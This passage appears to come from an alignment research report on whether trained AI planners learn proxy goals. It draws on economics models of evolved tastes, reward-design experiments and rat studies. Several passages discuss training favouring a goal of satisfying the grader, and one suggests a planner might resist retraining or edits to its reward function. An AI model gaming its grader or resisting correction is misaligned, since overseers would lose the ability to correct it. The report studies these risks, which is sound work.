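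But a planner's behaviour can change without its goal changing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct the misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They also found little evidence of a stable internal change that marks a misaligned model.

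The toy example also assumes that the planner stores its goal separately from everything else it has learned. Carlsmith questions this by comparing two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he handles the animals. If an AI's goals are mixed up with its skills in this way, giving it a new goal takes many changes, and the few bits needed to specify the goal understate the difficulty.

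### Where the advantage goes

If a model already has the relevant concepts and any of them takes the same length to specify as a goal, simplicity no longer favours proxies, and reward has more influence on which goal the model learns. A coding model that aims at neat code loses reward whenever a neat program fails the tests, and one that aims at what the engineers want loses reward whenever the grader is wrong. Training may therefore favour the goal of satisfying the grader, which avoids both losses.

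Much depends on what "the grader" refers to in the model's goal. Hubinger thinks the goal is unlikely to be the reward signal itself, since the signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings, and expects the simplest pointer to lead to something about people. With the variable addresses in the toy example, "what the user wants" might take 10 bits to specify and "the number that will update my parameters" 23. That 13-bit difference could determine which goal the model learns if both earned the same reward, but probably not if a faulty test regularly favoured one of them.

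Training could also produce a planner that pursues proxies because local search may build planners for proxies before planners for the objective. This argument is weaker here because a language model has already learned a good deal about how tests and neat code relate to what engineers want. Early rewards could still give the planner a lasting tendency to pursue neat code if the order of training matters enough.

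The evidence is mixed on whether small accidents early in training affect what a model learns. Hubinger cites a study in which researchers trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some of the copies handled new tests in completely different ways. This suggests that early accidents can matter. He also cites networks that made little progress on arithmetic for a long time and then settled on exactly the right method, which suggests that early accidents can't matter much. He leaned slightly towards the second view.

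Zhang and colleagues later varied how fast models learned during narrow training to try to push them towards different solutions. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well but had better broad alignment. Together with their prediction result, this suggests that what a model learned beforehand matters more than the exact path of its later training. They didn't test planners or reward training, so an early reward could still have a lasting effect in those cases.

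Proxies are still somewhat easier to act on. A model can quickly tell whether code is neat, but working out what an engineer wants may take a lot of reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expect that pressure to answer quickly would make planners less likely to develop, but would make any that did develop more likely to pursue proxies. This pressure is weaker for models that can reason at length before answering.

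### Compression and the number of human proxies

Another argument is based on the number of possible proxies. Hubinger and colleagues reason that far more goals fit the training data by accident than match the original objective everywhere, so a few of the accidental ones are probably shorter than any correct one. This works well for stored goals but less well for pointers, because a pointer to a complicated concept can be as short as a pointer to a simple one.

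In reply to Turner, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument that training is more likely to find a design that needs fewer parameters. Such a design leaves the other parameters free to vary, so more versions of the network implement it. For example, if a network has 100 parameters with two possible values each, a design that fixes 30 of them has 2⁷⁰ versions, which is 1,024 times as many as the 2⁶⁰ versions of a design that fixes 40.

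Wentworth therefore expects an AI's values to come from a small set of simple things. He roughly estimated that human values come from tens of simple proxies, by which he meant something like hardwired reward circuits, and guessed that modern AI training would produce fewer.

Turner replied that a planner would keep running out of time if it searched for the best way to serve a fixed goal in every situation, so storing ready-made responses helps. Another commenter thought compactness could equally favour a short rule that produces different goals in different circumstances. A third doubted that gradient descent favours short programs, and suggested it may instead favour large regions of similar networks, each containing many different bundles of habits that perform about equally well.

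Wentworth's estimate of tens is also a guess about the number of reward circuits, and a person may want many more things than that. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing people's inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The first figure fits Wentworth's estimate, since thirty circuits at 100 lines each would take 3,000 lines. If rewards mainly serve to create values, the second figure is a better guide to what a planner would pursue.

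*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language, and that reward is only one of the things that connect them to behaviour, along with copying what other people do and approve of. If that is right, we can't infer much about how many goals a person has from the number of reward circuits.

A planner might also simplify its values after it has acquired them. *Value systematization* gives the example of utilitarians, who start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The essay describes a trade-off between simplifying values and keeping existing ones. A short goal could therefore replace a long list of proxies without any pressure from training, but it would summarize those proxies and needn't match the original objective.

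### A test of the pointer account

To measure some of these requirements, researchers could train two language models on the same text, except with every mention of a certain concept removed for one of them. They would then reward both models for plans that serve the concept, in tasks where a simple cue nearly always gives the same answer. They would record how many examples of conflict between the cue and the concept each model needed before it followed the concept in new settings, and how small an adapter could produce that change. Limiting how long the models could reason would show how much the computation at run time matters.

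The experiment would need responses of similar length, given what happened in *An Emergent Mirage*. The researchers would also need to check that a model that ignored the concept could still plan for it when asked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* takes a similar precaution by measuring capability alongside misalignment and comparing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

If the pointer account is right, the model that has read about the concept should need far fewer conflicts than the other model, and it should need hardly more for a complicated concept than for a simple one. If brevity still favours proxies, it should need many more for the complicated concept. If early training decides the outcome, rewarding only the cue at the start should make the model slow to give it up, even though it understands the concept.

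## Whether an ideal designer would also use proxies

Yudkowsky argues that people still have separate drives for food and sex because evolution, unlike his imagined engineer, can't redesign a working brain. Several economists have argued that even a good designer would often keep these drives. If a planner has mistaken beliefs that its designer can't correct, it may achieve more of the original objective by also valuing things like food for their own sake. Reinforcement learning researchers found similar results when they searched for the rewards under which simple agents did best.

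### How much to like the act

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models a single decision. An animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating food it has found. It succeeds if it then survives long enough to reproduce. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the true gain from accepting is Δ = p − q. An animal that knew both numbers would do best to accept whenever Δ was positive.

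This animal has only a noisy signal of each number, and from the two signals it forms an estimate of the gain, δ. Success gives it a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. The act of accepting may also give it some utility of its own, y, whatever happens next. It therefore accepts if

y + δ > 0

If y is zero, the animal eats only because it expects eating to help it reproduce. If y is positive, it also likes eating. When the economists say that evolution chooses y, they mean that animals with a better y leave more young.

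To find the best y, suppose selection raises it very slightly. This changes the animal's decision only in close cases, where δ was just below −y. The animal now accepts in those cases, and its success rate changes by the average true gain among them. Raising y therefore pays as long as that average is positive, and lowering it pays if the average is negative. At the best y,

E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0

The left side is the average true gain when the animal estimates the gain at −y. The argument assumes that the average true gain never falls as the estimate rises.

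Setting y to zero in this formula shows that an ideal designer would attach no value to the act itself if and only if the animal is right on average when it is indifferent. Even a quite ignorant animal can meet this condition if its errors cancel out in the close cases. Conversely, Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the animal's beliefs about both options are correct on average, but it overrates the act whenever the choice is close. A good designer would make that animal dislike the act slightly.

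The best y therefore depends on both how useful an act is and what mistakes the animal makes about it. A designer needn't make courtship enjoyable for an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from people's enjoyment of sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept this account of why tastes exist but accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of concluding that tastes have no correlation with fitness. That would be a bad inference, since animals may systematically underrate the most useful acts, but it isn't clear that Samuelson and Swinkels made it. In one example, they expect a strong liking for acts with a large average benefit, and they also mention the urge to flee from dangerous animals.

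### A case with numbers

In another of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The animal takes both signals at face value. For example, it might be able to see how good a patch of food is but not how risky it would be to go hungry.

With y = 0, it accepts when p is larger than the noise, which happens with probability p. Its success rate is

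∫₀¹ [p·p + (1 − p)/3] dp = 1/2

It would also succeed half the time if it ignored both signals and always accepted, so its deliberation gains it nothing.

When the animal estimates the gain at t, the true gain averages 1/6 + t/2. The animal is indifferent when t is 0, but accepting would then raise its chance of success by 1/6 on average, so it rejects too often. The best y solves 1/6 − y/2 = 0, which gives y = 1/3.

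An animal that likes the act this much accepts with probability p + 1/3 when p is below 2/3, and always accepts when p is higher. Its success rate is 85/162, or about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would accept only when p was above 1/3, and would succeed 5/9 of the time, or about 55.6%. Liking the act therefore recovers four ninths of the success rate the animal loses by not knowing q.

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the animal must use one rule to turn every signal into a probability, so the designer cannot simply tell it to ignore the worthless signal. With y = 0, no such rule helps, because any rule that treats a higher signal as a higher probability leads to the same choices.

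They defend the assumption by comparing how much selection would have to build in each case. Selection can slightly adjust how much animals like carrots and keep whatever works, without anything in the animal representing vitamin A. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be a far larger job. They estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, which people seem partly born with, fits in a couple dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands and probably still guide eating less well than people's tastes do.

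The assumption is reasonable for evolution, but it is also the point of disagreement with Yudkowsky. His engineer replaces hunger with a belief that food improves fitness, which in this model means correcting the animal's beliefs and setting y to zero. Both accounts agree that a planner with good enough beliefs needs no separate taste for food. But Yudkowsky's account assumes that evolution can't easily replace the drives, while Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it can't easily supply the knowledge that would make them unnecessary. A human engineer could replace the drives but may still have trouble supplying the knowledge, because she may not know how to put what she knows into a form the planner can use.

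### Temptation and fear

In the economists' model, even some apparent flaws in human motivation are useful. Suppose an animal can get a steak either by hunting or by eating one that lies in front of it. In both situations, rejecting the steak gives a success rate of 1/2, though the animal's signal about this is noisy, and accepting gives 9/16 on average. The chance of success from accepting ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt but only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak at hand, and the animal can see the actual chance each time. Its judgment is therefore more useful for hunting, where a bad prospect can be very bad, so the best bonus for accepting is only 1/8, compared with 3/8 for the steak at hand.

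If the animal can have only one taste for steak, selection can set it at 1/8 and make the animal lose 1/4 whenever it leaves a visible steak uneaten. Together these produce the right bonus in both situations, but they also produce temptation. A person built this way may hide the cashews before dinner, because seeing them and not eating them is the worst outcome.

Fear works similarly. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one traveller in 1,000 on each trip and gives the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who eat it survive and learn to avoid it. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that selection should favour a fear of snakes that persists even when the traveller has been told the swamp is safe. A fear that gave way to such assurances would be less useful, because they are sometimes wrong.

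### Too few children to learn from

Yudkowsky argued that an animal with poor beliefs can't learn which of its habits lead to more offspring by watching the results, because offspring come too late to show which actions helped. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) adds that even a parent who knew exactly which choice had led to which birth would have too few births to compare.

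Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the two probabilities the other way round. The individual tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more, or tosses a coin if they tied. It picks A with probability

(2/3)(2/3) + ½ · 2(1/3)(2/3) = 2/3

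so it commits to the worse option a third of the time. Ten trials of each would cut the error to about 6%, but by then the individual would have had about 30 offspring. Meanwhile, individuals born with a taste for A average 5/3 offspring and those born with a taste for B average 4/3, so over the generations the first kind takes over. The taste carries the experience of many ancestors, which no single life could supply.

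Robson compares the result to the chess program Deep Blue. It could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had to score the positions where its search ended by which pieces were left and where they stood. He suggests that such scores could come from the records of many complete games. Food and sex would then be like a rook or a bishop, good to have at the point where planning stops.

The comparison is helpful, but a chess program doesn't value rooks for their own sake. It will sacrifice every rook it has for a forced checkmate, because the score only estimates its chance of winning and a forced checkmate guarantees the win. The score is therefore closer to the beliefs of Yudkowsky's robot than to hunger, which doesn't go away when a person learns that another meal will do her no good. Limited foresight explains why a planner needs value estimates for food, but not why it values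 food for its own sake. That takes a further argument, such as Samuelson and Swinkels's point about errors the planner can't correct.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson studied an individual choosing repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds, and showed that a simple rule combined with the right utility function leads to the best choice. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that the rule isn't simple for an animal, which would have to keep a running total of the difference between the two gambles. A more plausible rule would be to stick with a gamble that has just paid off well enough and otherwise switch, but an animal following that rule might keep switching forever. Vromen thinks Robson has shown that being clever benefits a creature that already has utilities, but hasn't explained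 where the utilities came from.

He also finds no evidence that human ancestors ever competed with the automata in Robson's comparison, whose choices were all inborn. These are good objections to Robson's account of what happened. They weaken the claim about design less, because it depends only on the arithmetic point that a creature that judges its options by a handful of births will often judge wrongly.

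### Two sources of knowledge

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) treats evolution as a principal and the individual as its agent, like the owner of a firm and its manager. Here the principal sets the agent's aims, so the difficulty is that each has information the other lacks, rather than the usual problem in economics of an agent with different aims. For example, countless generations have "established" that fat is good to eat, but only the hunter can see where the deer are today.

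Suppose a forager has to choose an amount of fat to eat, x. The ideal amount, σ, is uncertain, and her fitness is

F = −(x − σ)²

Ancestral experience puts the ideal at m, while her own observations put it at t. The best choice is a weighted average, λm + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. Rayo and Robson show that she will make this choice, without knowing m as a fact, if she maximizes the expected value of

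U = F − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − m)²

For example, let m be 10 and t be 4, and let the ancestral estimate be three times as precise as hers, so that λ = 3/4. If she cared only about fitness, she would eat 4. With the extra term, she loses 3(x − 10)² for eating x instead of 10, so she eats 8.5, which is the best choice given both sources of information. If her own estimate has a variance of 3, the expected squared error falls from 3 to 0.75. The extra term grows as ancestral experience becomes more reliable relative to hers, and vanishes when her own information is perfect.

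Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island, who will worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous over the whole trek. It makes sense to leave the decision about whether to cross a river mostly to the hiker, because there are many good reasons to cross one but very few to approach a polar bear.

An animal that knew m could want fitness alone and would also eat 8.5. Rayo and Robson accept this and reject the design only because it doesn't describe people. For example, women aren't born knowing that their children's health depends on whether their immune system is compatible with the father's, but men with compatible immune systems apparently smell good to them. An automaton with an inborn response to every local condition would do equally well, though its list of responses would be immense. Rayo and Robson suggest that it may be "harmless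 phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry, that one of these designs evolved rather than another. This concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, because their model then explains why proxies can be as good as the alternatives but not why people have them, which would be a matter of history.

The economists' ideal planner also has different desires from Yudkowsky's first human planners. Rayo and Robson's forager wants both offspring and a certain amount of fat, and Samuelson and Swinkels's animal assigns success a value of 1 however much it likes eating. The direct desire for offspring disappears only in the extreme case where the individual's own information is worthless. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes early humans who pursue the reinforcers and have no desire for fitness. The economists' models therefore can't by themselves explain a planner that pursues only proxies. That explanation also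 requires either evolution's difficulty in giving early humans a concept of fitness or Robson's point that births are too rare to guide anyone.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on learning agents in simulated worlds. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest expected fitness over its lifetime, averaged over the environments it might be born into:

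r* = arg max E[F(h)]

h is the history the agent produces when it uses reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the maximum is over all the reward functions the agent could use. A reward for fitness alone is always one of the candidates, so r* can't do worse than that reward. The experiments examined whether r* does better, and why.

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6×6 grid that walls divided into four rooms. Two corners held boxes, and which two varied between environments. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

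The best of these reward functions rewarded the agent for eating and gave it less reward for being hungry beside a box it had just opened. Agents with this function ate more meals than agents with the best function that rewarded only eating. An agent rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed again, whereas an agent with the best function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both.

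In a harder version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still penalized hunger less when the agent opened a box. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before doing so had any benefit, and was ready when the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness could have learned nothing during the first half of its life, because its actions did not affect its fitness.

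The second experiment is more relevant to this report's question because the agent was a planner. Its environment was a small maze with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, out of sight. The agent built a model of the maze from experience and at every step planned the best course of action according to that model. But the model did not include memories of where the agent had recently looked, so it predicted worms wherever the agent had found them before.

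| What the planner was rewarded for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating worms only (fitness) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating worms, and doing what it hadn't done lately | 408.7 |

The planner rewarded only for worms got stuck waiting for food that wasn't there. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, and with it the planner searched the corridors systematically, even though its model was just as wrong. Yudkowsky had argued that a planner needs no curiosity if its model includes the fact that investigation is often useful. This planner's model didn't include that fact, and the reward for novelty made up for it. Yudkowsky's engineer could reply that a memory of the corridors already checked would have fixed the underlying problem, which is true for a maze this small.

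Singh and colleagues concede something similar about the boxes. A simple reward for fitness would have been enough for their agents to learn the best behaviour if they had lived long enough in an unchanging world and used a learning method sure to find it. But fitness depends on the whole life, including the time spent learning.

Proxies also need careful tuning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched 3,240 reward functions for an agent that gained fitness only from being fed but couldn't eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst. The penalty worked best at about 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions led the agent to drink enough but eat too little. So although an ideal designer would use proxies for a limited agent, a careless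 designer could easily do worse with them than without them.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), extend the idea from evolution to engineering. They argue that a designer can get more of what she wants by giving a limited agent goals that differ from hers. One common limitation is short foresight, which engineers usually handle as Deep Blue's did, by scoring the positions where the search stops. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), the same researchers compared this method with changing the rewards themselves. They showed that, for many planners, any such scoring can be matched by some reward function, while some reward functions produce behaviour that no scoring of end positions can. This extra freedom improved performance when the planner took other shortcuts besides stopping its search early. That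 is part of the reason, missing from the chess comparison, to change a planner's rewards as well as its estimates.

### When the agent learns better

In all of these models, the designer has less reason to use proxies as the agent's knowledge improves, but the agent does not necessarily stop pursuing them. Suppose the animal in the worked case, which likes the act by 1/3, learns that q is 1/3. It now accepts whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is always, so its success rate falls to 50%.

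| What the animal knows about q | Doesn't value the act (y = 0) | Values the act (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Its true value | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste partly made up for the animal's ignorance before, but now it cancels the whole benefit of the animal's knowledge. A designer who saw this would set y to zero, but the animal has no reason to do so. By its own utilities, always accepting is worth 1/2 for success plus 1/3 for the act, or about 0.83. Without the taste, it would accept only two times in three and succeed 5/9 of the time, which by the same utilities is worth 5/9 + 2/9, or about 0.78. Samuelson and Swinkels don't consider an animal that can edit its own tastes, but with these numbers such an animal would keep this one.

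They advise people whose feelings and reasoning disagree to treat the feelings as evidence. A pregnant woman's cravings may reflect what helped past pregnancies, so she has some reason to follow them even if she can't explain them. An urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter reflects a risk of famine that most people in rich countries no longer face, so they have reason to resist the urge. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to be healthy and regards hunger as a clue, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants the meal for its own sake and already knows how it will affect her.

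Korb and Brumley's simulation also shows tastes persisting across generations. They let a taste for one of two actions evolve in a population that at first underrated that action. The taste reached an average of 0.88 when the ability to predict never evolved, 0.84 when prediction began to evolve 150 steps after the taste, and 0.63 when both evolved from the start. They conclude that tastes which evolve first survive the arrival of prediction. But the simulation makes this survival easy because the odds of success for each action were fixed, so an agent that already chose the better action lost nothing by liking it too much. In the worked case above, an excessive taste lowers fitness, so selection would gradually reduce it.

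Selection can make such corrections by slightly changing how much animals like something, and Samuelson and Swinkels think such changes arise easily. But selection is slow, and Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the arrangement they describe may no longer serve fitness now that people have contraception.

Engineers can act sooner. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method that adjusts an agent's reward function while the agent is still learning, so a designer could remove a proxy once it stopped helping. This should work well for a planner that looks up its current reward function every time it plans, as the one in the worm maze did. But if past rewards have already given the planner values of its own, as Turner expects, changing the reward function would only begin to retrain it, and by then the planner might have learned enough to resist.

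## Where planning animals get their values

When a rat plans, it relies largely on a record of how good each outcome was when the rat last experienced it, and the record can be out of date. Unlike the planner in the worm maze, the rat doesn't seem to look up its reward function each time.

### Telling a plan from a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food or may be acting on habit. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell the difference. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. Back at the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that had no reason to connect the food with illness.

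Pressing produced no food during this last test, which psychologists call an extinction test. If it had, even a rat with only habits could have found the food disgusting and learned to stop. To stop without tasting the food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. The whole procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a 2022 review, rodents, primates and some birds are extremely sensitive to such changes in what their actions bring.

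After long training, however, rats keep pressing a lever for food that has become worthless to them. Steven Byrnes gives a human example in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, where someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may set off towards it without thinking of candy. Value has spread from the candy back to the walk, as it spread from the ice cream to the shop front. An animal that can plan may therefore act on something simpler than a plan, so its lever pressing is evidence about its planner only if the pressing drops when the food loses its value.

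### A full rat that still works for food

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let half of them eat freely before an extinction test. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, even though food should have been worth less to them, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while full. The 2022 review reports that rats trained while full likewise don't press more when they become hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry.

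Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst. For six days, 32 rats alternated between days of free water and days when they had gone 22.5 hours without any. On three of those days they tried a flavoured drink, half the rats when thirsty and half when not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked.

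| State when the rat first tried the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row weren't thirsty, but they worked at least as hard for the drink as the thirsty rats did. When pressing produced the drink again and they could taste it while not thirsty, their pressing fell to 77% of its earlier level. With only eight rats in each group, the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, but the last group pressed reliably less than the others.

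A second experiment ruled out the possibility that those rats were just sluggish or that the cage had lost its appeal. Each of 36 rats earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain, and had tried only one of the drinks while not thirsty. When the experimenters tested them without thirst, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that drink.

A planner that behaves like this could be working with a simple formula:

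value of pressing = P(drink | press) × V(drink, current state)

The rat learns the first factor by pressing the lever. It learns the second, the drink's value, by drinking, and it learns a separate value for each state, thirsty or not. If it has only had the drink while thirsty, it uses the value it learned then even when it isn't thirsty.

Dickinson and Balleine concluded that a planning animal learns the value of an outcome from its felt response to it, a process they call *incentive learning*. The body makes a drink more or less pleasant according to need, and the planner records how pleasant it was rather than calculating the drink's current value from the need itself.

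Byrnes retells Dickinson's story of experiencing the same thing on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His body had learned overnight to reject watermelon, but he had still planned his morning around how it tasted the day before.

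Later studies have replicated the basic result. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found it with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, and found that it depended on how much training the rats had received. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports it in mice that were first given a sugar solution when barely hungry and later given it after 16 hours without food, though the groups were small, with five and eleven mice.

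Rats that work for very weak sugar water are an exception. They adjust to thirst at once, perhaps because the sugar water tastes like plain water, which they have often drunk when thirsty. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla also questioned whether an animal always has to taste a food again before its plans change.

### What the planner inherits

Yudkowsky never described how a newly evolved planner could connect to existing rewards, and incentive learning is a good candidate. The planner only has to store how an outcome felt and recall this when it imagines the outcome again, so it needs no inborn list of what is good for rats. Anything that triggers an innate reward can then become a goal, including a lemon-flavoured starch solution that the rats' ancestors never encountered. This looks like the modest addition that his argument requires, although we can't determine from experiments on living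 rats how many mutations it took.

His argument also requires the rewards to have come first. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that they could have. Preferences, which rank a creature's actions by its present state, such as drinking above eating when it is thirsty, are useful even without a model of the world. A model is useless without preferences, because the creature has no reason to do one thing rather than another. As evidence, he cites simple reinforcement learning programs that learn good behaviour with preferences and no world model. He admits that such programs often get help that no animal gets. A chess program, for example, receives the exact position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

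Still, the full rat doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's description of a planner that works out how to get existing reinforcers, because it works for food that would hardly reward it now. It is pursuing a value it learned from earlier rewards, as Turner expects trained systems to do, although this value lasts only until the rat next eats the food. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes makes the general point that an agent uses learned values to judge plans that look far ahead, and the reward function can correct those values only after the agent has acted. A full rat wastes only a few presses as a result, but the delay matters much more if nobody can undo the plan, as with a plan to edit the reward function.

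### The salt lever

Animals can sometimes revalue things without new experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did to the lever. A second lever signalled sugar water in the same way, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

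One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, and the next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found the salt solution disgusting. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not just made them more active. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

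Learning had connected the lever with a salty taste. The rats had no experience from which to learn that the taste would now be good, so that part was probably inborn. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. In a simplified form, it is

value of the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned in the past, κ depends on the state of the body and equals 1 in ordinary conditions, and the last term is the value of whatever follows the cue. Suppose r is −2 and nothing follows. With κ at 1, log κ is 0 and the cue is worth −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the cue is worth about 3. Multiplying r by κ couldn't produce this reversal, because −2 times any positive number is negative. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt cue and not for the sugar cue.

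Other experiments fit this account. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that drank a sour or bitter liquid during their first salt deficiency because they had previously tasted it mixed with salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neuron activity fell below its resting level when rats with normal salt levels tasted salt. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had. The same event can therefore trigger opposite dopamine signals, depending on the body's needs.

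Byrnes says the experience may not have been entirely new to the rats. They may have been slightly short of salt at times, and their feed may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have learned the rule in a mild form. He thinks an inborn rule is more likely.

### Excitement without a plan

The salt experiment shows that a bodily need can immediately change how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but not that the need changes the animal's plans. The rats chewed the lever, but nothing they did to it had ever affected whether they got salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived.

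One older result seemed to show planning. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats that were salt-deficient for the first time pressed more on a lever that had earlier given them salty water. Dickinson and a colleague followed this up in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified version of their design, salty water was behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salty-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself now and then. For the other half, the doors were swapped.

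The experimenters then sealed both doors and made the rats salt-deficient. A planner that wanted salt should have pressed the lever only if the lever had opened the salt door, but both groups pressed it equally often. Rats that had tasted more salty water during training also pressed more. Byrnes suspects that the cage reminded the rats of salt and excited them, and that pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do.

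Both kinds of control can appear within seconds of each other. In Balleine's hunger experiment, the full rats that had never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever but seldom pushed open the flap of the food tray a few steps away. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) therefore proposes two routes by which hunger and thirst affect an animal's actions, one of them through cues the animal associates with the outcome. Byrnes thinks distance decides which route matters, because predictions of a bodily reaction, such as disgust, fade when the outcome is even a few steps or seconds away, whereas a general sense that something is worth doing can spread back through a long plan. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the taste and stayed until it came, while rats pressing the food lever had to walk to the tray and open its flap to get the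 food. Salt and food differ in other ways too, so distance may not be the whole explanation.

If he is right, a rat's inborn knowledge of what its body needs affects its immediate reactions but not its longer plans, which require experience first. That supports the inheritance argument in the case that matters most, planning several steps ahead. Even the inborn rule is about the taste of salt rather than survival or offspring.

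### Current in place of food

In all these experiments, the rat got the rewarding event and the reward signal together. James Olds and Peter Milner separated the two in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode was in certain regions, the rats pressed again and again, although they got no food, water or other external reward.

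This doesn't show that the rats were aiming at the signal. If the current strengthens whatever the rat has just done, pressing will increase even if the rat has no goals. A rat that does plan could have stored the effect of pressing as a good outcome because it felt good last time, just as the thirsty rats stored the drink. Neither explanation implies that rats normally eat for the sake of the signal. To want the signal itself and look for new ways to produce it, a rat would need some idea that food and current have this effect in common, and there is no reason to think rats have one.

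It is also unclear what the current gives the rat. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into liking, wanting and learning, which can occur separately. The current could make a rat want to press without giving it any pleasure. A planner that aimed at "the reward signal" might then pursue enjoyment, craving or the strengthening of its own habits, which would require different plans.

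### Rewards for goals an experimenter invents

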